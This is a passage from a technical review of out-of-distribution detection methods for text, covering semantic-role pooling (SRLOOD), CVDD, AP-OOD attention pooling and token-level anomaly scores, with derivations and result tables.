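| With roles | 25.4% | 25.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| With roles and the guessing task | 18.3% | 19.9% | 0% | 4.8% |

The second row seems to strongly support adding roles, at least with MSP and energy. But on TREC-10, adding roles alone raised FPR95 slightly, from 6.5% to 6.9% with MSP and from 4.6% to 5.1% with energy. FPR95 fell there only when the guessing task was added too.

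The ablation also has a serious confound, because no row has the three extra transformer layers without the roles. The first row has neither. The full model has 392 million parameters, about 10% more than RoBERTa-large, and the extra layers could improve the classifier's logits without the labeller. Adding ordinary tokens to [CLS] could also help regardless of how SRLOOD groups them, as it did for Chen, Bi and colleagues. Two controls would separate these explanations: a model with the extra layers but no roles, and one that replaces the roles with random word groups of the same size.

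Zou and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how they chose their settings. They write that they selected all hyperparameters by performance on the test sets, but two sentences later they write that they tuned them on the development sets. They chose the share of hidden tokens by average detection performance on the benchmark, which requires OOD data. If test results guided these choices, the reported gains are overstated, and selection alone could explain a difference as small as 0.9 points.

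### Does it catch subtle OOD text?

Zou and colleagues' main argument for roles is that a single vector misses OOD texts that resemble the training data. Their benchmark can't test this well, because nearly all of its pairs are far-OOD. For near-OOD text, they give a classifier trained on IMDB a handful of TREC-10 questions and WMT16 sentences that mention films. They report that SRLOOD flags these texts and that Zhou and colleagues' earlier method misses most of them.

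But in their own detailed results, the earlier method has an FPR95 of 0% on both datasets when it uses the Mahalanobis distance. The misses must come from a weaker score, probably MSP or energy, with which the method accepted between 50% and 56% of the texts in these datasets. With the Mahalanobis distance, it would have caught the examples without using role labels.

Representing roles separately may still help, because an odd token is averaged with fewer others. In the earlier dilution example, one odd token in 100 moved the average by 0.6 standard deviations. If that token is an agent and the text has 25 agent tokens, the agent average moves twice as far, by 1.2 standard deviations. For a score that uses only the agent average, AUROC rises from 66% to about 80%, but FPR95 is still about 67%. The gain is smaller if the other roles add noise to the score.

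A long text also has many events. An IMDB review of 230 tokens might contain 20 verbs, but SRLOOD has only one vector for all the agents, so it doesn't show which agent did what to whom. The method therefore suits single sentences better than reviews.

A held-out newsgroup would be a more informative test, and so would sentences with the agent and patient swapped, such as "The postman bit the dog". Swapping them keeps every word the same and changes only who did what to whom, which is what SRLOOD is meant to represent.

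### When the labeller is wrong or there is no verb

SRLOOD depends on a second model, a semantic role labeller, which has its own training distribution. Shi and Lin measured the labeller's F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The score was 88.8 on text from the domain the labeller was trained on and 82.0 on text from another, even though they gave it the verb in both tests. So the labeller makes more mistakes on the kind of text that an OOD detector has to recognise.

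These mistakes don't always hurt detection. If the labeller puts the wrong words in the agent vector, that vector may look unusual, and the detector may flag OOD text because of the mistake. In ID text with typos or odd syntax, the same mistake can cause a false alarm. Researchers would need to test a detector with correct labels written by hand to find out how much the labeller's mistakes affect its scores.

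Some texts have no clear verb. *Exploring Non-Verbal Predicates in Semantic Role Labeling* (Orlando, Conia and Navigli, 2023) gives the example of a headline that begins "Sensational robbery at the bank during the night". The noun "robbery" expresses the event, so a labeller that looks only for verbs misses it. In the paper's experiments, a strong labeller trained only on verbs had an F1 for assigning roles of 84.7 on events expressed by verbs and 16.4 on events expressed by nouns. Training on both raised the F1 for nouns to 76.1 but barely helped with adjectives, where F1 was 25.6 on a broader test set.

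Orlando and colleagues note that such events are common in headlines, tweets and dialogue. Headlines and tweets are also among the harder test sets used by Baran and colleagues. Film-review snippets may have the same problem, since many are phrases like "a smart, funny thriller", and this could partly explain why SRLOOD does worse on SST-2. This is a guess, because Zou and colleagues do not report results by sentence type.

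Even a sentence with a verb can lack a role. In "Barack Obama went to Paris", Shi and Lin label Obama as A1, the thing in motion, which leaves no A0, the agent. The average of an empty set is undefined, and the description of SRLOOD gives no rule for this case. If the code uses zeros instead, the absence of an agent becomes a feature. The detector might then flag a normal text because it has no agent, or distinguish two datasets by their style while appearing to distinguish them by the events they describe.

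### Scoring entities and slots

Other methods score each phrase of a particular kind separately. Virtual assistants, for example, fill "slots" such as an artist or an album. *Novel Slot Detection* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the request "play is this my world by leo arnaud", made to an assistant that has a slot for artists but not for albums. The assistant should recognise "leo arnaud" as an artist and flag "is this my world" as a slot of unknown type. A single score for the whole request could not show which part was unfamiliar.

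Wu and colleagues hid some slot types from training and scored each token by its maximum softmax probability or its distance from the known slot types. With 15% of the types hidden, the best F1 for single words was about 54 on one dataset and 52 on the other, and the best F1 for exact phrases was 32 and 51. These figures are modest, and they depend on thresholds set using validation data with labelled unknown slots. *Actively Discovering New Slots for Task-oriented Conversation* (2023) criticises the task as oversimplified and the datasets as simulated.

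A detector that scores parts can miss an unfamiliar kind of part if unlabelled examples of it are already in the training text, as they often will be in real conversations. Wu and colleagues normally removed from the training data every request that contained a hidden slot type. When they instead left those requests in and labelled the unknown phrases as belonging to no slot, the model learned to treat the phrases as background, and the word-level F1 on the first dataset fell from about 54 to 2.

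A system also has to find a phrase before scoring it. He, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Sequential Labeling via Uncertainty Transmission*, study this problem in named entity recognition, which finds names and assigns them types such as "person". If a recogniser extracts "Obama was" instead of "Barack Obama", the phrase has no correct type, so it is neither ID nor OOD. They therefore test how well wrong phrases and OOD entities are detected separately, then combine the two results in a weighted sum. Zou and colleagues have no such test for their agents and patients.

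He and colleagues' model estimates how much evidence the training data provide for each possible label of a token, then adds evidence from the other tokens through a form of attention, so a name gets more support in a familiar sentence than in an unfamiliar one. On a set of restaurant queries, this improved AUPRC by 5.5 points. *E-NER* (2023) reports a similar gain of 5.3 AUC points for OOD entities over a standard recogniser that scores whole phrases. Both results suggest that scoring phrases can work when the system's task is to get the phrases right.

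### Odd parts and odd combinations

A text can also be unusual when every part of it is familiar. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) distinguish odd parts from odd combinations of parts in images. If baskets are the familiar class, a bucket has an odd part because the texture of its body is different. A cup may have only parts that resemble a basket's, but the combination is odd because the handle is in a different place. Their detector, CoOD, has a score for odd parts and another for odd combinations, which compares the arrangement of the parts with that in training images. On generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, CoOD had an AUROC of 94.2%, while most rival detectors were between 50% and 60%.

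Language has the same two cases. Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020) describes CFQ, a dataset of questions in which elements such as "directed" and "Inception" occur in both the training and test questions but in different combinations. In *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021) tried to detect such questions with a semantic parser, a model that translates a sentence into a formal query or command. They used the uncertainty of the parser's output instead of distances between embeddings. A single transformer had an AUROC of 92.9% on CFQ, and an ensemble of six models reached 96.7%.

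They also used a simpler dataset of commands, where training included "jump" and "run twice" but not "jump twice". The single transformer detected these new commands with an AUROC of 99.5%. The parser translated fewer than 1% of them correctly, so flagging them was justified. On another split, the parser translated 90% correctly and the AUROC was only 86.7%. The commands are artificial and use a small vocabulary. The method also needs a model with a structured output.

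SRLOOD has no separate score for combinations, but its joined vector can detect some of them. Suppose that in the training texts vets treat animals and doctors treat people, with exceptions in 5% of cases. Let the agent feature a be +1 for a vet and −1 for a doctor, and the patient feature p be +1 for an animal and −1 for a person, with all four equally common. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If a detector scores the two roles separately and adds the results, every sentence gets a² + p² = 2. The Mahalanobis distance of the joined pair is

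(a² − 1.8ap + p²) / (1 − 0.9²)

The score is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.1, for a vet who treats an animal, and 3.8/0.19 = 20 for a doctor who treats an animal. Neither the doctor nor the animal is unusual on its own, but the second score is high because the pair breaks the correlation between who gives treatment and who receives it.

Representing agents and patients separately works only if each text has one event. "The vet treated the dog and the doctor treated the child" has the same agents and patients as "The vet treated the child and the doctor treated the dog". SRLOOD averages the two agents and averages the two patients, so it can tell these sentences apart only if RoBERTa's token embeddings retain some information about who treated whom.

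## Can a detector learn which tokens to look at?

SRLOOD groups tokens by a fixed linguistic rule and needs a second model to apply it. A detector can instead learn from its training texts how much weight to give each token. AP-OOD (Hofmann et al., 2026) does this with attention pooling, which averages token embeddings using weights set by a learned query vector. On the summarisation benchmark, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best of the other methods tested. On translation the improvement was much smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%.

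### CVDD, a forerunner

Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019) built an earlier detector of this kind, Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*. CVDD starts from GloVe or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. A small network then computes r different sets of weights for each text, called attention heads. Head k produces a weighted average mₖ of the word vectors and has its own learned reference point, the context vector cₖ. The score is the average cosine distance between the two:

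s(x) = (1/r) Σₖ ½ [1 − cos(cₖ, mₖ)]

Training on normal texts makes these distances small. A penalty also pushes the context vectors towards right angles with one another, so that the heads don't all learn the same thing. When Ruff and colleagues trained ten heads on film reviews without sentiment labels, one gave most weight to words like "great" and "superb", another to "awful" and "stupid", and a third to "plot" and "scenes".

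A detector trained only on normal text can reach a perfect training score by mapping every text to the same point, but it is then useless. CVDD makes this difficult because the word vectors are fixed and each mₖ must be a weighted average of them. A collapse would still be possible if all the training texts shared a word, so it probably helps that Ruff and colleagues removed common words like "the" first. They write that the word must also occur in the same place in every text, but the place shouldn't matter, since the weights depend on the words, not their positions.

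CVDD was not clearly better than plain averaging. With GloVe vectors, CVDD with ten heads averaged an AUROC of 93.4% over seven classes of Reuters news, compared with 93.3% for a one-class support vector machine on averaged word vectors. On six newsgroup subjects, CVDD with three heads reached 65.5% and the simpler method reached 71.4%. With fastText, CVDD was 3.6 points ahead on Reuters and the two methods were level on the newsgroups. The comparison slightly favours the simpler method, because Ruff and colleagues report its best result over four settings but CVDD's average over several.

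On newsgroups, the best single head reached an AUROC of 77.2%, better than the average of the heads. But choosing that head requires labelled anomalies, so the result mainly indicates that uninformative heads can dilute an informative one.

### From the Mahalanobis distance to attention pooling

CVDD learns its token weights and its reference points separately. AP-OOD uses the same vector w to set the weights and to measure the distance. It works on the token embeddings of the summariser or translation model itself.

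The derivation starts from the Mahalanobis distance between a text's averaged embedding z and the training mean μ. This distance is a sum of squared differences along separate directions:

(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)²

One way to choose the vectors wⱼ is to take directions along which the training embeddings are uncorrelated and divide each by the standard deviation in that direction. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, this gives w₁ = (0.5, 0) and w₂ = (0, 2). A text two units from the mean along the second axis again gets (2 × 2)² = 16.

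The next step is to replace the average. Because z averages the token embeddings h₁ to hₙ, wᵀz is the average of n numbers, the dot products wᵀhᵢ. In that average every token has a weight of 1/n. AP-OOD instead gives token i the weight

pᵢ = exp(β wᵀhᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β wᵀhₖ)

and computes the pooled value

a(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵀhᵢ

The constant β, called the inverse temperature, controls how unequal the weights are. At β = 0 all tokens count equally and a(x) is the ordinary average. As β grows, a(x) approaches the largest dot product in the text. Changing β therefore moves attention pooling between the average, which dilutes a single odd token, and the maximum, which misses a slight shift in many tokens.

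Suppose 99 tokens in a text have a dot product of 0 with w and one has a dot product of 6. The pooled value is 0.06 at β = 0, 0.26 at β = 0.25, 4.8 at β = 1 and almost 6 at β = 2. If the odd token's dot product is −6 instead, it gets almost no weight at β = 1, and the pooled value stays close to 0. The detector needs another vector, pointing in the opposite direction to w, to detect that token.

The last step replaces the training mean. AP-OOD joins all the training texts into one long sequence of tokens and pools it with the same w and β. The resulting number, the prototype a(D), takes the place of wᵀμ. With M vectors w₁ to w_M, the distance is

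d²(x) = Σⱼ [aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(D)]²

At β = 0, every aⱼ(x) is wⱼᵀz and every prototype is wⱼᵀμ (exactly, if the training texts are equally long). The formula then reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, provided there are as many vectors wⱼ as embedding dimensions and they correspond to C⁻¹.

### Training on in-distribution text alone

AP-OOD learns the vectors by making the distances of ID texts small. Without a further condition, the best solution would be w = 0, which gives every text a distance of zero. The loss therefore includes a term that depends on the length of w:

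L = (1/N) Σᵢ d²(xᵢ) − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²

As wⱼ shrinks towards zero, −log ‖wⱼ‖² grows without limit, so training cannot collapse in this way.

The logarithm also sets the scale of each vector, which is easiest to check at β = 0. Let v be the variance of the averaged training embeddings along the direction of w, and ℓ the length of w. The contribution of this vector to the loss is

ℓ²v − log ℓ²

This is smallest when ℓ² = 1/v, so the length of w is one over the standard deviation, as in the Mahalanobis distance. The logarithm comes from the Gaussian density, where a narrower distribution has a higher peak.

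At that length the contribution is 1 + log v, so training favors directions with little variance. More generally, training pushes the detector toward a quantity that is nearly the same in every ID text. A text is suspicious if this quantity has a different value.

By the same calculation, when β = 0, every vector would minimize its term of the loss by pointing in the same direction, the one with the least variance. This is because the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per vector, and unlike CVDD it has no penalty that keeps the vectors apart. So although the Mahalanobis distance is a special case of AP-OOD's formula, training with β = 0 does not generally produce it. With a positive β, the loss can have several minima, and different vectors can converge to different ones.

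### The two-token example

Attention pooling separates the ID and OOD texts in the example where averaging cancelled their difference. An ID text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). We set w = (1, 1) and β = 1 and ignore the noise.

The ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Their weights are

e² / (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.982 and e⁻² / (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.018

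so the pooled value is 2 × 0.982 − 2 × 0.018 ≈ 1.93, which is 2 tanh(2). The training corpus contains the same two kinds of token in equal numbers, so the prototype is also 2 tanh(2), and the squared distance of an ID text is 0. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0 with w. Their pooled value is 0, and the squared distance is 1.93², or about 3.7. With the noise from the original example, ID texts have squared distances of around 0.02, so the two groups remain far apart.

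The vector w = (1, −1) works just as well, but it detects the presence of an unfamiliar kind of token rather than the absence of a familiar kind, as the first vector did. Both ID tokens now have a dot product of 0, while the OOD tokens have dot products of −2 and 2 and a pooled value of 1.93.

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this example with a figure that uses a different form of attention, in which a token's weight depends on its distance from w instead of its dot product with w. The loss then has two minima, one at each place where ID tokens occur, and training moves w into one of them. On real summarisation data, this form of attention did much worse, with an average FPR95 of 46.7% compared with 4.0% for the dot product. The figure illustrates well why unequal weights help, but it doesn't depict the detector that produced the main results.

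### Heads and queries

Each vector w so far has been a head of its own, contributing one squared difference to the distance. AP-OOD can also give each head several vectors, called queries. With T queries in a head, the softmax runs over all pairs of a token and a query:

pᵢₜ = exp(β wₜᵀhᵢ) / Σ exp(β wₜ′ᵀhₖ)

where the sum covers every token k and every query t′. The head's pooled value is the weighted sum of all the dot products, and it contributes only one squared difference. A token can therefore raise the pooled value by matching any of the queries. If some news articles open with a place and others with a date, for instance, a head with a query for each could treat both openings as normal, while two separate heads might count the missing one as a deviation.

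Hofmann and colleagues compared different ways of dividing 1,024 queries among heads. They chose that total so that AP-OOD had as many learned numbers as the covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis distance. The best division was 512 heads with two queries each, which had an average FPR95 of 3.6% on summarisation inputs. The average was 5.7% with 1,024 heads of one query each and 30.4% with a single head of 1,024 queries. Having many separate squared differences therefore matters more than having many queries in each.

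Adding more parameters raised the average AUROC further, to 99.4% for the largest configuration tested, which has 1,024 heads of 16 queries each and about 17 million parameters. Hofmann and colleagues chose the best β separately for each size.

### Using auxiliary outlier data

When auxiliary outlier data are available, AP-OOD treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is in-distribution and trains a two-class classifier. For N ID texts and N′ auxiliary texts, the loss is

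L = [Σ_ID d²(x) − λ Σ_aux log(1 − exp(−d²(x)))] / (N + N′)

The first sum is small when ID texts are close to the prototypes, and the second is small when auxiliary texts are far from them. An auxiliary text with d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 to the second sum, and one with d² = 3 adds 0.05. The constant λ sets how much the auxiliary texts count.

Hofmann and colleagues describe this as a smooth transition from training without outliers to training with them. But setting λ to zero in the second loss doesn't quite give the first, because the second has no log-norm term to keep the vectors from shrinking to zero. When λ is above zero, the auxiliary texts prevent this, since an auxiliary text with a distance of zero would make the loss infinite.

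### Results on summarisation

The main test used PEGASUS, a pretrained summarisation model, fine-tuned on XSUM's BBC articles. The best competing method was Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map the averaged embeddings of ID texts close to a single point and scores new texts by their distance from it. Hofmann and colleagues applied both detectors to the token embeddings of the input article and, separately, to those of the generated summary. The FPR95s were:

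| OOD text | Deep SVDD, article | AP-OOD, article | Deep SVDD, summary | AP-OOD, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 74.2% | 12.9% | 77.7% | 29.6% |
| Newsroom | 36.1% | 5.8% | 20.7% | 28.2% |
| Reddit posts | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 3.2% |
| Samsum dialogues | 0.7% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| Average | 27.8% | 4.7% | 32.3% | 16.3% |

With the article as input, two thirds of the average improvement comes from CNN and Daily Mail and almost all the rest from Newsroom. AP-OOD thus helps most on near-OOD text, where single-vector detectors are weakest. The gap on CNN and Daily Mail is also far larger than the variation between five training runs, which had a standard deviation of less than two points for each method. (The abstract on the conference website gives slightly different averages: there, Hofmann and colleagues report a drop from 27.8% to 5.9% for summarisation and from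 75.2% to 68.1% for translation.)

Another experiment varied only β, with 256 heads of four queries each. It is the best evidence that unequal token weights cause the improvement:

| β | FPR95, article: CNN and Daily Mail | FPR95, article: average | FPR95, summary: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 58.6% | 59.5% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 25.4% | 53.9% |
| 0.25 | 11.1% | 4.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 5.9% | 16.6% |
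| 1 | 38.8% | 10.9% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 18.2% | 18.3% |

At β = 0, AP-OOD does worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance, whose average FPR95 on articles is 39.7%. This fits the earlier calculation that training at β = 0 gives all the heads the same best direction. A simpler reason is also that, with equal weights, the four queries in a head act like a single averaged vector, so 256 heads can measure at most 256 of the 1,024 dimensions. Part of the improvement from β = 0 to β = 0.25 therefore comes from the extra directions that the queries add once the weights are unequal.

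A logistic regression trained on web pages can recognise CNN articles from averaged embeddings, so averaging keeps the information needed to recognise them. AP-OOD's achievement is to find a useful difference without training on examples of other text.

Average AUROC stays above 94% for β between 0.25 and 2, so Hofmann and colleagues can fairly call it "relatively insensitive" to β in that range. But for CNN and Daily Mail articles, FPR95 rises from 11.1% to 63.3%, so a poor choice of β would lose most of the advantage on the hardest set. The best β also differs between articles and summaries.

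This matters because ID text alone isn't enough to choose the best β. Hofmann and colleagues chose such settings by AUROC on a validation set of auxiliary outlier data, even for the version they call unsupervised. That version doesn't train the vectors w on outliers, but someone with no outlier data would still have to guess β. Even so, on articles, every positive β in the table gives a lower average FPR95 than Deep SVDD.

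The theory behind the score explains less than the experiments. Hofmann and colleagues prove that a text is OOD under the density definition if any single head gives it a sufficiently extreme value, assuming that the pooled values are Gaussian. This would justify scoring a text by its most abnormal head, the one with the largest dⱼ² − log ‖wⱼ‖², but they instead sum this term over all heads. They justify the sum as a bound on the extreme term. In the sign convention used here, the sum should then never exceed the largest term, but it can, since two heads with terms of 1 and 2 have a sum of 3.

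The sum is nonetheless the better score. Its average FPR95 was 5.9% on articles and 16.6% on summaries, compared with 10.5% and 30.0% for the most abnormal head. The gap was largest on Samsum dialogues, while the two scores were about equal on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A dialogue probably differs from a news article in many ways at once, and a sum can combine deviations that are unremarkable separately.

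Text length may also affect the pooled values, because a longer text is more likely to contain a token with a high dot product. If the dot products in normal text follow a standard Gaussian distribution and β = 1, the expected pooled value is 0 for a text of one token and close to 1 for a text of several hundred. The prototype, which is computed from the whole corpus, would also be 1. AP-OOD could therefore assign a text a larger distance just because it is short. Cutting all the texts to the same length would show whether this contributes to the results on dialogues and Reddit posts.

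### Summarisation with auxiliary data

Auxiliary data nearly solve the summarisation benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues trained four detectors on the embeddings of 100,000 ID articles and 10,000 texts from the C4 web collection. The average FPR95s on articles were:

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 22.8% |
| Logistic regression on the averaged embedding | 1.0% |
| Deep SAD | 0.7% |
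| AP-OOD | 0.1% |

Deep SAD is a version of Deep SVDD that also pushes auxiliary texts away from the central point. AP-OOD is the best of the four, but it beats logistic regression by less than one percentage point. Logistic regression also beats AP-OOD trained without auxiliary data, which had 4.7%. So for a news summariser with access to a broad sample of web pages, learning the token weights adds little benefit.

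AP-OOD's advantage is larger when auxiliary texts are scarce. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translation from a less widely spoken language, for which a large and varied collection may not exist. AP-OOD had the highest AUROC of the four detectors at every number of auxiliary texts they tried, and its AUROC rose as they added more. On the two far-OOD sets, though, eight auxiliary texts were enough for near-perfect detection with every method except the relative Mahalanobis distance.

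The choice of auxiliary data also determines what the detector learns. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the boundary may be in the wrong place if the outliers in training differ from those the detector encounters in use. The translation results include an example.

### Why translation gains so little

On the WMT15 translation benchmark, the best competing method was perplexity, computed from the translation model's own probabilities. These are AP-OOD's results for each test set when applied to the token embeddings of the generated translation, first with ID data alone and then with 100,000 auxiliary sentence pairs:

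| OOD text | AUROC, ID data only | FPR95, ID data only | AUROC, with auxiliary data | FPR95, with auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | 94.4% | 26.4% | 97.1% | 19.5% |
| Film subtitles | 91.4% | 49.4% | 95.3% | 30.0% |
| Koran | 81.5% | 80.5% | 97.7% | 13.7% |
| Medicine | 78.7% | 62.3% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| News discussions, first set | 75.7% | 80.4% | 91.5% | 51.9% |
| News discussions, second set | 75.4% | 81.6% | 91.3% | 50.9% |
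| News articles | 64.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 66.3% |
| Law | 57.4% | 88.2% | 56.6% | 97.2% |

Without auxiliary data, the detector accepts 94.2% of the news articles, about as many as random scores would. AP-OOD beats perplexity on all eight sets by AUROC. But by FPR95, AP-OOD does worse on the Koran and all three news sets than a score based on the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are over possible next words.

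Hofmann and colleagues explain why scores based on the model's predictions are more competitive in translation than in summarisation. A source sentence has few acceptable translations, so an uncertain model is probably processing unfamiliar text. But an article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can be uncertain about which words to use even when the article is normal.

This explains perplexity's relative strength, but not why AP-OOD performs much worse in translation. The number of acceptable outputs should matter less when AP-OOD is applied to inputs, yet its average FPR95 on inputs rises from 4.7% in summarisation to 75.3% in translation. The Mahalanobis distance's average rises from 39.7% to 80.5%. Even perplexity's average is higher in translation, at 77.1% against 63.2%, so the translation test sets are harder for all three methods.

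One possible reason is text length. AP-OOD relies on quantities that are nearly constant across ID texts. Almost every news article may contain at least one token that matches a given w, while a single sentence often will not. The pooled values of ID sentences would then vary widely, and an OOD sentence would have to be very unusual to stand out. Joining several sentences from the same source before scoring would test this explanation.

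The training data could also be too varied. All the XSUM articles come from one broadcaster and share a house style, while the translation data come from several kinds of source and so have fewer regularities in common. It is also doubtful whether the legal text should be labelled OOD, which may add to the problem.

The results with auxiliary data suggest that missing information in the embeddings isn't the main problem for news or the Koran. On the Koran, adding this data lowers FPR95 from 80.5% to 13.7% with the same translation model. The model's token embeddings therefore contain a difference that AP-OOD can use, but AP-OOD doesn't learn which difference to measure when it trains on ID data alone.

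Auxiliary data raise FPR95 from 88.2% to 97.2% on law and from 62.3% to 80.5% on medicine. The detector apparently learns the wrong boundary here, because it is trained to separate WMT15, the translation model's training data, from the auxiliary web text. If legal sentences are closer to WMT15 than to the web text, the detector will tend to accept them.

### A generative language model

PEGASUS and the translation model both have an encoder that reads the whole input before a decoder writes the output. Current large language models have only a decoder, which reads and writes from left to right. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on one small decoder-only model, Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The OOD texts were posts from the forum 4chan, companies' annual reports, articles about long Covid, clinical records and tweets.

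AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 77.6% for perplexity, 69.3% for Deep SVDD and 67.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of its lead over perplexity came from the 4chan posts, where AP-OOD scored 88.0% and perplexity 65.1%. Its lead was smaller on FPR95, where lower is better: AP-OOD averaged 55.8% and perplexity 59.3%. AP-OOD did worse than perplexity on 4chan posts by this measure, accepting 88.3% of them while perplexity accepted 72.7%.

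The experiment shows that AP-OOD can run on a decoder, but Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, so the result gives little evidence of how well AP-OOD would work on a large one. Hofmann and colleagues expect further difficulties with large models. Developers often keep the training data secret, and the data are so broad that it is hard to find text clearly outside them. A large language model is also trained in several phases on different data, which makes it unclear which distribution should count as in-distribution.

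## How can each token be given its own anomaly score?

AP-OOD gives tokens different weights but still produces a single distance for the whole text. Someone acting on a flagged text usually also needs to know where the problem is, such as which line of a server log is corrupt. DATE, TokenCore, SIM and DiFA therefore give each token its own score. All four train on normal text alone, so they have no real examples of the anomalies they must find.

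### Spotting replaced words

*DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) creates its own training labels by replacing half of the words in normal news items with random vocabulary words. It then trains a small transformer to recognise the replacements. At test time the network is given unaltered text, and each token's anomaly score is the network's estimated probability that the token is a replacement.

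Suppose that a token has probability p given the rest of the text, and that the vocabulary contains V tokens. A random replacement has probability 1/V. Originals and replacements are equally common in training, so an ideal network would give the score

s = (1/V) / (p + 1/V) = 1 / (1 + pV)

A token that is ten times as likely in its context as a random draw scores 1/11, or 0.09, while one that is a tenth as likely scores 10/11, or 0.91. A higher score means that the word fits its place in normal text less well.

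Manolache and colleagues train DATE's network from scratch, because a pretrained model has already processed text like the anomalies and might treat it as normal. In one example, a network trained on sports news gives high scores to political words in a report about Hong Kong. But they had no word labels, so they could only evaluate the scores of whole texts, with an average AUROC of 90.0% on news. The TokenCore, SIM and DiFA papers have word labels, but none of them uses those labels to test DATE.

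### Distance to the nearest normal token

TokenCore, which Cao and colleagues released in January 2026, needs no training beyond storing examples. It starts from BERT's token embeddings. BERT splits unusual words into pieces, but people label whole words, so TokenCore first merges the pieces by taking the largest value in each coordinate. If a word's two pieces have the vectors (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (−0.1, 0.4, 0.3), the word gets (0.2, 0.4, 0.9).

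TokenCore then stores the vector of every word in the normal training texts in a memory bank. The score of a new word with vector e is the distance to the closest stored vector m:

s = minₘ ‖e − m‖

This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, applied to words instead of texts. Because BERT's vectors depend on context, the bank contains many versions of each common word. Suppose it includes "cold" from positive restaurant reviews that praise the cold beer. The word "cold" in a complaint about cold food then gets a high score only if the context puts its vector far enough from the stored ones.

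Cao and colleagues tested TokenCore on their three token-labelled sets: text messages with injected gibberish, restaurant reviews with complaints, and sentences with grammatical errors. They compared it with six general anomaly detectors on the same BERT vectors. These are the token-level results for the strongest of them:

| Detector | SMS: AUROC | Reviews: AUROC | Grammar: AUROC | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
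|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 81.6% | 70.5% | 50.2% | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| ECOD | 81.9% | 70.4% | 44.6% | 65.6% | 4.8% |
| LUNAR | 67.3% | 82.5% | 60.5% | 70.1% | 3.4% |
| TokenCore | 67.9% | 82.7% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 3.6% |

ECOD measures how far each coordinate of a vector lies in the tail of the training values and adds the results. LUNAR trains a neural network on the distances to a word's nearest neighbours.

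TokenCore has the highest average AUROC, but its lead over LUNAR is small. The two simple statistical detectors score about 14 points higher than TokenCore on gibberish and have a higher average AUPRC. On the reviews, TokenCore has the best AUROC, but its AUPRC is 5.3%, compared with 8.7% for ECOD.

### Do embeddings smooth over errors?

Cao and colleagues attribute the weak results on gibberish and grammar to BERT. They argue that its vectors mainly represent meaning, so differences in spelling and grammar change them little. In *SIM*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation and show that the BERT vectors of "am" and "is" are more alike than those of "good" and "stupid".

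BERT's pretraining makes this plausible for grammar. BERT has to predict hidden words from their context and restore some randomly replaced words, so its last layer has to represent what a word should have been. If "is" appears where "am" belongs, the last layer's vector for "is" could move towards the one for "am".

Token scores from earlier layers can detect grammatical errors, however. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the token vectors of 1,000 ordinary English sentences, separately at each layer. They scored each token by its negative log-likelihood, which ranks tokens in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance, and added up the scores in each sentence. They tested how often an incorrect sentence scored higher than its corrected version. At layer 9 of 12, BERT's best layer, the incorrect sentence scored higher in 95.3%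 of pairs that differed in subject-verb agreement and in 97.0% of pairs with errors like "that grocery stores". Across a wider set of tests, accuracy fell sharply at the last layer.

The type of distance also affected accuracy. With RoBERTa, it was 83.0% on the full set of 67,000 pairs with a full covariance matrix and 75.2% with a spherical one, which is equivalent to using the Euclidean distance from the mean. Guessing would give 50%.

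TokenCore's task is harder, because the sentences in a pair differ only in the error. In "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", one of the test sentences, the sentence only has to score higher than the version with "disgust". A token-level detector has to rank "disgusts" above "casseroles", "Kayla" and the correct words in every other sentence. Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that rare words score higher than common ones, especially in the lower layers. Their results therefore don't show that a middle layer would solve token-level detection, but they do make the Mahalanobis distance at a middle layer an obvious baseline. None of the three papers with word labels includes it.

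Most of the evidence suggests that misspellings are not smoothed away. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature" that BERT splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". Combining the vectors of these pieces does not produce a vector close to that of "nature". Li, Liu and Gao, in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, likewise found that language models cannot accurately infer a word's meaning when noise changes its pieces. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) found that even BERT's higher layers encode how a word is spelled. A misspelled word's vector can therefore be far from that of the correct word, which should make the misspelling easier to detect.

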